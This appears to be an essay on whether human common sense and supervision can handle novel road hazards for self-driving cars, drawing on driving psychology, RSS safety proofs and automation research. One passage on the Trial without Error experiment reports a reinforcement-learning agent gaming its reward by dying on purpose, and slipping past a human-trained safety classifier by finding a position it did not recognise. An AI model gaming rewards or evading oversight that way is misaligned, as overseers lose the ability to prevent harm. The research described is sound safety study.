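The rolling ball example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a child runs out from between parked cars on 1 of every 10,000 passes along a street, and that a ball rolling out multiplies the odds by 1,000. The odds then rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:10, which raises the probability of a child running out from 0.01% to about 9%. A shield without a variable for balls would still use 0.01%.

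The clue also reduces the time lost to caution. Driving 50 metres at 20 mph instead of 30 mph takes just under two seconds longer. A driver who slowed down on every pass would lose about five hours for each child who ran out. Slowing down only after seeing a ball would take about 20 seconds for each child who followed one, but the driver would get no warning of children who run out without a ball.

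At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop. A driver who has already slowed to 20 mph and is ready to react in 0.75 seconds needs about 12 metres. The table shows what happens if the child appears 20 metres ahead.

| Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Result at 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
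| 30 mph | 1.5 s | 33 m | Hits the child at 30 mph |
| 30 mph | 0.75 s | 23 m | Hits the child at about 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 1.5 s | 19 m | Stops with about 1 m to spare |
| 20 mph | 0.75 s | 12 m | Stops with about 8 m to spare |

The driver in the first row is still reacting when the car reaches the child. This driver may know that children chase balls, and may even remember it on seeing the child, but by then it is too late. In this example, slowing down also matters more than being ready to brake, because a driver who thinks "there may be a child" but keeps going at 30 mph still hits the child.

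### Why having knowledge is not enough

People often fail to use what they know, even with plenty of time. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do about 90% at some less selective ones. They know enough arithmetic to find the mistake but don't use it, because an answer has already come to mind. A driver who has already thought "the road is clear" could make the same kind of mistake, though experiments are needed to show how often drivers do.

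Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored information to mind. People can therefore develop it only if their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Firefighters can learn the signs that a burning house is about to collapse, but they had no chance to learn about a fire in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding had been unexpectedly damaged.

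Novel road scenes seem to fail the second condition by definition. Even a familiar hazard like the ball gives drivers little practice. On the invented figures, a driver who has seen ten balls roll into the road has about a 39% chance of never having seen a child follow one. Drivers can also wrongly learn that speeding past parked cars is safe, because they can do it thousands of times without meeting a child, and this feedback doesn't correct their overconfidence. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people usually cannot tell which of their intuitions come from skill.

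A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that people learn about children by having been children, raising them and watching them play, rather than by driving. These settings are regular and give plenty of feedback, so a driver who sees a ball in the road for the first time may already have decades of relevant experience. This is the main reason to expect common sense to work in scenes that a driver has never met. However, Kahneman and Klein warn that expertise in one task often fails to carry over to a neighbouring one, and that professionals find it hard to see where their expertise ends. Knowing that children chase balls probably carries over well to driving, but experience of garden puddles may be a poor guide to the depth of a flooded underpass.

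The argument is also stronger if people need only notice that something is odd. Kahneman and Klein consider recognising an anomalous situation a mark of genuine expertise, and some doctors are good at sensing that a case fits no familiar category. A driver who cannot work out why there are bins in the road could still notice that they don't belong there, and slow down. The conclusion would then be only that people notice when a scene is unusual and become cautious, which is much easier than identifying every hazard.

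But the cautious response depends on the situation. Slowing down is sensible when there are bins in a side street but dangerous on a level crossing. Lehman and colleagues similarly criticise software that detects unfamiliar inputs because it may correctly flag a new situation without helping to decide how to respond.

An algorithm would not necessarily do better. Kahneman and Klein do cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the experts were better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. But the conditions for using an algorithm include a list of variables that its users trust, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changes in the world will make it obsolete. An improvised closure does not meet the first two conditions and probably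 does not meet the third. These findings therefore give little reason to trust either an algorithm or a person's intuition in a truly novel scene.

### Machines can learn what nobody can write down

Machines can learn some things that people cannot write down. Polanyi's own example was recognising faces. Nobody has written down how people do it, but software now does it too, because engineers trained it on large numbers of photographs instead of giving it rules. Children also learn to tell dogs from cats without rules. The argument from tacit knowledge therefore counts against models that engineers write by hand, but has much less force against models that learn from examples.

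In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus already accepted that neural networks avoid his objection to rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared something of their bodies and needs. This worry is reasonable for a driving system, which has no experience of being a child or fearing a dog. Researchers can also test it as a prediction by showing AI models odd scenes.

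Lehman and colleagues give a more technical reason for doubt. They imagine a network that has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. If an unknown species has cap measurements between those of known edible ones, the network will classify it as edible, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone. This is a fair objection to a simple classifier, but it is less decisive against a model also trained on a great deal of human advice about leaving unknown mushrooms alone. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the training text of large language models contains human reasoning, and even discussions of Knight's kind of uncertainty, but they consider it an open question whether this can make up for a training method that assumes a fixed world. People are not a perfect standard either, since foragers sometimes poison themselves.

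Their evidence that people cope well with the unforeseen is weaker than it looks. They point out that Americans can drive in Britain without retraining, though uncomfortably, and in January 2025 they thought it exceedingly ambitious to expect the same of a self-driving system trained only in the United States. But American visitors know before they arrive that traffic keeps to the left, so they are adapting to a known, documented change.

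Lehman and colleagues also draw on evolution, which has produced many robust animals without any formal model of risk. An enormous variety of designs arose, and those that failed were eliminated. Even trilobites died out after flourishing for over 200 million years. We can infer little from the survival of a lineage about whether one driver will recognise one strange hazard. No road authority could adopt a method that relies on so many failures.

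### Can anyone prove that a car is safe?

If premise 1 is right, it seems to rule out any proof that a self-driving car is safe. A proof covers only the events in its model, and other events will sooner or later happen on an open street. Bridge builders also use imperfect models, and they compensate by adding a safety margin. The strongest version of the sceptical case is that a margin may not be enough for a car. Nobody knows the odds of the possible surprises, so nobody can calculate how large the margin should be, and nobody can tell from the model that it is too small.

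Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree with part of this. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to ensure that none of them will hit it, and that the only way to rule out that situation is to stay in the car park. They therefore try to prove that a car will never cause an accident, rather than that it will never be in one. The RSS rules express five pieces of common sense mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

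The first rule shows how the proof works. Let the rear car travel at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The rear car has a response time *t*, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The smallest safe gap is

*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*c*

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. Take two cars at 20 metres per second, with *t* at half a second and *a*, *b* and *c* at 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative, and they give a gap of about 29 metres.

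The proof is then by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must respond within time *t* by braking at a rate of at least *b*, and the formula ensures that the car restores a safe gap or stops without hitting the car in front. Every dangerous episode therefore ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this reasoning to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that if everyone on the road followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

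This narrower claim has the advantage of not requiring probabilities, because it holds for everything the other driver might do within the stated limits. Knightian uncertainty within those limits therefore doesn't undermine it. The limits are also public numbers that a regulator can debate. The statistical alternative looks hopeless by comparison. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and calculate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving. The driving would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

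The sceptic can answer that unforeseen events may exceed the limits the proof assumes. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs 34 metres, and the proof no longer covers a gap of 29. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would require 54 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally. They also reject simulation as proof of safety, because a new driving policy might behave oddly and confuse other drivers in a way the simulator does not model. A similar objection applies to any part of the street that their own rules leave out. The proof also covers only planning, and they handle sensing errors separately, with redundant sensors and statistics.

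Some researchers who want a formal check on self-driving cars think the usual kind is inadequate. The paper that introduces *certified control* names three properties that a runtime monitor must have, argues that the classic design cannot have all three in an autonomous vehicle, and proposes a different architecture.

The two sides mostly disagree about which claim should be called "safe". Under the RSS definition, a car that hits a hidden child can be blameless. An insurer might accept that definition, but the child's parents probably would not.

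The ball makes the definition harder to defend even on its own terms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their rules on the legal duty of care and want them to match how people interpret that duty. Many people would say that a driver who sees a ball roll out and does not slow down has been careless. If so, once the ball appears, it is no longer reasonable to assume that hidden pedestrians will stay off the road. RSS could accommodate this because its limits may vary with conditions, but somebody would have to specify which conditions count. That is easy for balls, but covering everything else that might warn a careful driver would require the endless list of premise 1.

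## Experiments on how people notice and judge hazards

A driver who sees a ball and slows down in case a child follows it is anticipating a hazard. Psychologists have used films, driving simulators and eye trackers to test how well people do this. The participants had no automation to supervise. They generally did best with familiar hazards that they had some reason to expect.

### Do hazard perception tests predict crashes?

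A hazard perception test measures how early a person spots a developing danger in a film of traffic. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception and risk-taking behaviours*, a study of medicinal cannabis users, describes a typical test. Participants watch 30 clips of real traffic, filmed from the driver's position. They click on another road user as soon as they can predict that it will force the driver to slow down or change course, and their score is their average response time. Scores on one test of this kind predicted how often drivers braked heavily in everyday driving.

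Great Britain and the Australian state of Queensland both made a hazard perception test part of licensing for new drivers. According to TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, Britain adopted the test because researchers could measure the skill reliably, experienced drivers were better at it, training improved it, and people who were better at it were less likely to crash.

Some of the best evidence linking hazard perception to crashes comes from Queensland. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) compared drivers who passed the test with drivers who failed it. Over the next year, those who failed were 25% more likely to crash while moving, excluding parking and reversing (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%), after adjusting for age, sex and how much people drove. If 40 in every 1,000 drivers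 who passed had such a crash, about 50 in every 1,000 who failed would. That difference would matter to a licensing authority, but the test result is of very little use for predicting whether an individual driver will crash.

The British test may also have prevented crashes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* reports an estimated reduction of 11%, or nearly 10,000 accidents a year. Some of this benefit probably comes from what people learn while practising for the test.

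These results support the claim only for ordinary hazards, because test clips need an agreed right answer and odd hazards may not have one. For example, a street closed with wheelie bins would make a poor test item if examiners disagreed about what a driver should do.

Response time also depends on both when drivers notice a hazard and how dangerous they think it is. A driver who clicks late may have seen a cyclist late, or seen her at once and thought she was no danger. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, warn that response times may not separate novices from experienced drivers in developing countries, where drivers meet more hazards. They showed 36 clips to 54 novices and 47 experienced drivers, blacked out the screen after each one, and asked questions based on "What happens next?" Because people have to make a prediction,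 their results depend less on how much danger they think deserves a click. Tests like this can still distinguish novices from experienced drivers, which suggests that experience improves prediction as well as speed.

### Looking where nothing has appeared yet

The most direct evidence on hidden hazards comes from eye tracking. In *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age on Risk Perception*, Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) put 72 drivers in a real car surrounded by screens. Of these, 24 were novices aged 16 or 17, 24 were experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and 24 were aged 60 to 75. They drove through 16 risky scenes. In one, a parked truck hid part of a pedestrian crossing, and the researchers recorded whether drivers looked towards the edge of the truck, where a pedestrian might have stepped out. No pedestrian ever did, because the researchers worried that drivers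 would become too alert if such risks kept materialising.

The table shows the share of drivers who looked at the critical place in four of the scenes.

| Scene | Novices, 16–17 | Experienced, 19–29 | Experienced, 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible pedestrian is about to cross at a junction | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
| A truck waiting to turn hides oncoming traffic | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| An oncoming truck hides traffic as the driver turns left | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
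| A parked truck hides a pedestrian crossing | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

Every group did worse when the possible hazard was out of sight. Across the three scenes with trucks, an average of about 9% of novices, 28% of younger experienced drivers and 59% of older drivers looked in the right place. The difference between the two younger groups was not statistically significant in any single scene in the table, but it was significant across all seven reported measures. *Attentional Control in Young Drivers* (Yahoodik, 2020) reports that in the 2005 journal version of the study, the three groups recognised 35.1%, 50.3% and 66.2% of the risks.

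People do anticipate hazards they can't see, and experienced drivers do so more often than novices. A 16-year-old surely knows that pedestrians use crossings and that trucks block the view, so if general knowledge were enough, the novices should have looked far more often. Part of the skill seems to be specific to driving, which weakens the reply that people can simply apply what they know about children and streets when driving. However, Pradhan and colleagues raise the possibility that novices can predict such risks when they are not also busy controlling a vehicle.

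Pradhan and colleagues think the older drivers look more carefully to make up for declining eyesight and slower reactions, since their death rate is almost the same as that of drivers in their early twenties. *The hazard perception ability of older drivers* (2008) reports that, among 118 drivers aged 65 and over, responses to filmed hazards became slower with age. Measures of contrast sensitivity and of the area over which a person can take in information at a glance accounted for the slowing. An older driver may therefore know where to look but still see the hazard late.

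Training can improve hazard anticipation without years of driving experience. Yahoodik describes a computer program called RAPT, which shows learners a risky scene from above and from the driver's seat and has them click on the places where a hazard might be hidden. In her own simulator experiment with 41 drivers aged 18 to 21, those trained with RAPT anticipated hazards in more scenes than those given a placebo course. She also cites a trial in which 2,251 newly licensed Californians took either RAPT or a control course. Over the following year, young men who took RAPT had a crash rate 23.7% lower than young men in the control group, but young women showed no benefit. An effect in only one sex could be due to chance, so the trial is encouraging but does not settle whether the training prevents crashes.

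RAPT drills people on a list of hidden hazards, and engineers can do something similar for a machine. For a hazard this familiar, a rule that somebody may step out from behind any vehicle parked at a crossing would at least be more consistent than the younger experienced drivers, most of whom never looked past the truck.

### Reading clues in the surroundings

Drivers can see some hazards directly, such as a wobbling cyclist, but have to infer others, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. In *Some hazards are more attractive than others*, Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012) tested learners, moderately experienced drivers and driving instructors on several types of hazard in a simulator. Learners took longer to look at hazards in general and were particularly likely to miss those hidden by their surroundings. Kahana-Levy et al. (2019) cite several other studies in which experienced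 drivers anticipated a hazard much sooner than young, inexperienced drivers when the clue was only indirectly related to it.

Crundall and colleagues also found that noticing a hazard doesn't always change how people drive. Moderately experienced drivers looked at hazards as early as the instructors did, but then spent the most time looking at them. Early detection led to differences in speed only among the instructors, and only for some types of hazard. The popular claim is about ordinary adults, most of whom don't have an instructor's training.

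People can also pick up subtle clues. The Psychonomic Society's *Watch out, driver! More attention paid to pedestrians facing the road* describes experiments in which participants responded faster to pedestrians facing the road than to those facing away from it. People seem to use the direction a pedestrian is facing as a clue to where that pedestrian may go next.

Malone and Brünken (2021), in *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness*, analysed 77 drivers in six simulated scenes, each with a clue that a driver could see from about 50 metres away. Between 40 and 10 metres before the clue, experienced and inexperienced drivers slowed almost equally, from an average of 60.7 to 48.9 km/h and from 60.8 to 49.6 km/h respectively. One explanation is that inexperienced drivers can use a clue in plain view because doing so takes only general knowledge. But one scene had a blind bend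 and another a right turn, where drivers would slow down anyway. The "experienced" group was also young, and its members needed only two years with a licence and 7,000 km of driving to qualify. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both against the value of experience and for common sense.

Experiments that use the rolling ball itself are hard to find. The closest clue in these studies is probably a playground, which *Knowing me, knowing you* used along with a bus station and a zebra crossing in a simulator study of drivers with partial loss of vision. The ball appears mostly in driving lessons. Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* lists it among common events and adds that the child who fetches the ball will probably run back with it. Driving Tests' *You are driving past a line of parked cars*, a New Zealand practice question, asks what to do when a ball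 bounces into the road, and the correct answer is to slow down and be prepared to stop.

Slowing down for a ball in the road is the most popular example of common sense, but people also learn it for their driving test. If drivers did it in an experiment, it would be difficult to tell whether they had worked out the danger or remembered what they were taught. A better experiment would add a clue that no instructor mentions, such as a dog's lead trailing out of a hedge.

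Drivers can't count on the child to notice them either. Medical Xpress (2014) reports research on children's awareness of things outside their focus of attention. A child zipping up a coat while crossing the road may not notice oncoming traffic, although an adult would have no trouble zipping up a coat and watching for traffic at once. A child chasing a ball is probably at least as absorbed.

### Missing something in plain sight

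People can fail to notice an obvious object when they are paying attention to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla costume or a woman with an umbrella walked across the scene, and 46% of the 192 viewers did not notice. People counting passes by the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often than people watching the team in white. Similarly, a driver looking for cars may notice something that looks like a car sooner than something that doesn't.

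Experts can also miss things they aren't looking for. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. None of the untrained people who did the same search saw the gorilla, so expertise may have helped a little. The radiologists were also far better at finding nodules.

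Traffic researchers call this kind of failure "looked but failed to see". *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* notes that people make these errors more often in visual searches when they divide their attention between two tasks. Such errors complicate the eye-tracking results, because Pradhan and colleagues counted a glance at the edge of the truck as a sign that the driver had recognised the risk, and some drivers may have looked there without noticing anything.

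Both gorilla experiments rely on what people say they saw, and recent work suggests that this somewhat exaggerates their blindness. In *Sensitivity to Visual Features in Inattentional Blindness* (2025), Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and colleagues asked people who said they had noticed nothing unusual to guess features of the unexpected object, such as its colour or location. As a group, they guessed better than chance, so some had apparently seen a little but were reluctant to say so. Even so, a driver probably needs more than a faint impression to brake in time.

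The gorillas were harmless and irrelevant to counting passes, whereas every driver wants to avoid hitting a child. This is a good reason not to treat the 46% as an estimate of how often drivers miss hazards. It is a weaker defence of common sense when the hazard is unforeseen, because a driver who has never thought of a particular danger cannot be looking out for it.

Knowledge can also direct attention to the wrong place. *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* reports that a cue pointing to the wrong location reduced correct answers about a hazard's location by 11%. Similarly, a ball rolling out from the left may draw a driver's eyes left just as a child runs out from the right to fetch it.

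### How surprise slows a response

People who notice a hazard and understand it still have to respond in time. Marc Green reviewed studies of braking in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) and concluded that expectation affects response time more than any other factor. Drivers who know they will have to brake take about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds to do so. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise, such as an object suddenly entering the road. At 30 mph, a surprised driver therefore needs about 10 metres more to stop than one who expected to brake.

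Gaspar, Neider and Kramer (2013), in *Falls Risk and Simulated Driving Performance in Older Adults*, measured how quickly older adults responded to unexpected events in a driving simulator. Those with a low risk of falling took about 1.7 seconds, and those with a high risk took about 2.1 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds and 28 metres in 2.1 seconds.

Much shorter reaction times usually come from people who were waiting for a hazard. MIT News reports that people need about 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a road hazard from a single glance, and that younger drivers detect hazards nearly twice as fast as older ones. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the 49 participants watched 200 videos in each test and responded with a toy wheel and pedals. They were ready to respond every time, unlike drivers on an ordinary trip.

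Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo doubt that a single reaction time means much in real traffic. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2024), they argue that people respond once they have enough evidence that events are not going as expected. If a car ahead brakes gently and then harder, there may be no obvious moment from which to measure a reaction time. A child stepping into the road would surprise a driver who assumed it was clear more than one who had seen a ball. On this account, a clue can speed up a driver's response even if the driver doesn't slow down beforehand.

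### Airline pilots and the unannounced stall

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies, so they are good subjects for testing whether people can still apply what they know when surprised. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies in a simulator, including an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the form familiar from training and at less predictable moments. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot.

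Annemarie Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty pilots had to recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They had more difficulty following the recommended steps when the stall surprised them.

These pilots knew what a stall was and had practised recovering from one, so only the timing of the emergency was new. Casner and colleagues think routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in responding but little in recognising what has happened and choosing a response. If surprise can disrupt a rehearsed skill, it seems optimistic to expect ordinary drivers to respond smoothly to a hazard nobody has ever described to them.

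The pilot experiments give more reason to worry about hazards that need an unusual response, such as a car stuck on a level crossing, than about bins in the road. Recovering from a stall takes several steps, and the most important one, lowering the nose, can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling. Most odd scenes on a street call only for slowing down, which drivers do hundreds of times a day.

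### When participants know that a hazard is coming

People in a hazard experiment usually have some idea that they will meet hazards. *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (2018) describes an experiment designed to create this expectation. Its 24 drivers, all from the Honda Research Institute, passed obstacles in a simulator, and a pedestrian walked out from behind the obstacle 30% of the time. On the invented street with parked cars, a child ran out on 1 pass in 10,000, so pedestrians appeared 3,000 times as often in the simulator. Drivers who slow down in those conditions have learned how the simulator works, and may or may not slow down on real roads.

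An explicit warning has a similar effect. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023), in *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving in light of defensive behavior theory*, had 36 drivers meet an oncoming car on the wrong side of a simulated road. When a phone alert had warned them, they slowed down in advance and reported less stress. This is evidence that anticipation helps, but the drivers did not have to infer anything from the scene, because the alert worked more like an electronic closure notice than like two bins and a plank.

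Another weakness of films is that the viewer doesn't have to drive. People who also steer tend to scan the road less and detect hazards later than people who only watch. Simulators solve this problem, but a crash in one hurts nobody, which may make people careless or willing to try things they would never do in traffic.

Researchers can surprise drivers in an experiment, but it takes some effort. In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, people drove their own cars on real roads, with a long preliminary drive to put them at ease before the incident that made them brake. Drivers will be suspicious after the first surprise, so each one provides very little data. It would also be unethical to use a real child as the hazard.

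The largest gap in this evidence concerns false alarms. Having to click on a particular road user discourages people from clicking at random, but an unnecessary click has no consequences, unlike unnecessary braking. In experiments with very short dashcam clips, drivers detected hazards well above chance, but away from motorways they were more willing to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. An hour in a laboratory can't show how often the same people would stop a car unnecessarily over thousands of uneventful miles, which a company would need to know.

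Experimenters have to think of a hazard before they can stage it. If they can script an improvised road closure, an engineer can add a variable for it to the shield's model. Experimenters can still present a scene that is new to the driver, and they should then record separately whether the driver saw the bins, what the driver thought they meant, and what the driver did. But they cannot sample hazards that are new to everyone, including the people who design experiments and shields. Those hazards appear only in records of what has gone wrong on real roads.

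## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

A person supervising an automated car doesn't have to steer or brake, so they might have more attention to spare for a sign propped against a wheelie bin. But they also have to judge whether the car will deal with the problem itself, which the driver of an ordinary car never has to do. Researchers have studied supervisors in video games, in driving simulators and on a test track.

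### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, the founding experiment on human intervention in reinforcement learning, Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to play an Atari game without causing any catastrophes. A human overseer replaced each catastrophic move with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. After about four hours, a classifier trained to imitate the overseer, called the Blocker, took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

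Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined a type of catastrophe for each game. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
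| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 |

The method worked in the first two games because the catastrophes were simple. In Pong, a move is catastrophic only if it takes the paddle into the forbidden zone, and 120 examples were enough to train the Blocker. The Blocker then worked on agents with different designs, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

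Agents trained with penalties but no blocking caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the zone, it no longer received penalties, and with further training it gradually forgot what it had learned and entered the zone again. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, like a post-shield.

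Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in many ways and could benefit from dying. Dying at the right moment let it repeat part of Level 1, where points were easier to earn than on Level 2. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to stop it. No human was watching by then, though a human overseer would surely have understood that the Coyote is just as deadly in a corner.

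The human overseers also made mistakes. After the Blocker failed, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 frames they had used to train it. The retrained version had a twentieth as many deaths.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need far too much human labour in more complex settings. They estimate the time as

time = seconds to judge one frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

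For Pong, the human time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The total was low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 frames. If training had started with such an agent, teaching the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or roughly 330 eight-hour shifts. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. The paper puts the human time for this game at a year or more. *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by co-author Evans, puts it at three years per game.

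The experiment tested whether a person can apply a known rule for several hours and whether software can copy the result, not whether people recognise novel hazards. The overseers were two of the researchers, who knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe before they started. A last-moment correction was also enough to prevent these catastrophes. Evans says blocking would be much harder with a truck speeding on a slippery road, and suggests that overseers could leave a wide safety margin by stepping in early. On a road, early intervention would also mean more false alarms.

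Later studies reduced people's work or changed their task. Bharat Prakash and colleagues (2019) combined a Blocker with an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, which reduced the need for human intervention in small grid worlds. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou had a person take over from an agent in a driving simulator and trained the agent directly on those takeovers. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Matthew Rahtz and colleagues used recordings of people behaving safely to train a neural network that simulated the environment. People then judged behaviour in the simulation, so they did not have to intervene in real time. Unsafe behaviour fell to about a tenth of the level seen with standard reinforcement learning. These methods make better use of human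 judgement about dangers researchers already have in mind, but a simulation learned from safe recordings may well leave out a danger that nobody in the recordings met.

Saunders and colleagues also suggested letting the overseer rest until the agent is about to enter an unfamiliar situation. They pointed out that the software deciding when to call the person must then never miss a novel catastrophe. The software would therefore have to do the hardest part of the job, noticing that something is new.

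### Bainbridge's argument and the decline of vigilance

In the Atari calculation, a safer agent requires more hours of supervision per catastrophe. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a related problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator therefore has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Manual skills fade without use, and an operator who has only been watching has a poorer understanding of what the process is doing. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than normal while out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

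Her argument applies especially to a person supervising a system with a formal shield, because the better the engineers have covered ordinary hazards, the rarer and stranger the hazards left for the supervisor will be.

Bainbridge also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such findings that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

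Supervisors' performance also declined in simulated driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Supervisors of a Level 2 car did about as well overall as people driving manually, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones. Making tired supervisors more cautious would therefore not restore their ability to tell the two apart.

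### Drivers who watched themselves crash

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied 106 Volvo employees, none of them developers of automated driving, on a test track in Sweden. Each sat behind the wheel of a car that drove itself very reliably but needed supervision. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The car in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable replica of a stationary car.

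In the first of three experiments, the researchers gave 30 drivers brief instructions and had the car brake for the obstacle automatically. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time during the trip, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered round it, five of them after the car had begun to brake.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. They had received fuller instructions. Sixteen had read a short manual about the car's limitations, and 60 had taken a class about a week earlier on which situations the car could not handle. All 76 also got reminders when they looked away too much. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

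Victor and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of expectations: drivers saw the obstacle but thought the car would deal with it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers further in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and report that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act. Some never put their hands on the wheel. One driver had been about to steer but held back, explaining, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag."

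This driver understood garbage bags well enough but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Half an hour of smooth driving had made that prediction reasonable. An ordinary driver who sees something in the lane can steer or brake immediately. A supervisor also has to consider what the machine will do, and general knowledge of objects and people doesn't help much with that.

Waiting to find out whether the car will brake also uses up the time available to stop. In the first experiment, the car began to brake about two seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, which at 70 km/h is 39 metres away. A driver who waited until that point and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would need 27 metres to stop. This leaves about 0.6 seconds to realise that the car isn't braking and press the pedal, but even drivers who know they are about to brake take about 0.7 seconds. The driver probably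 could not stop in time but might still steer round the obstacle.

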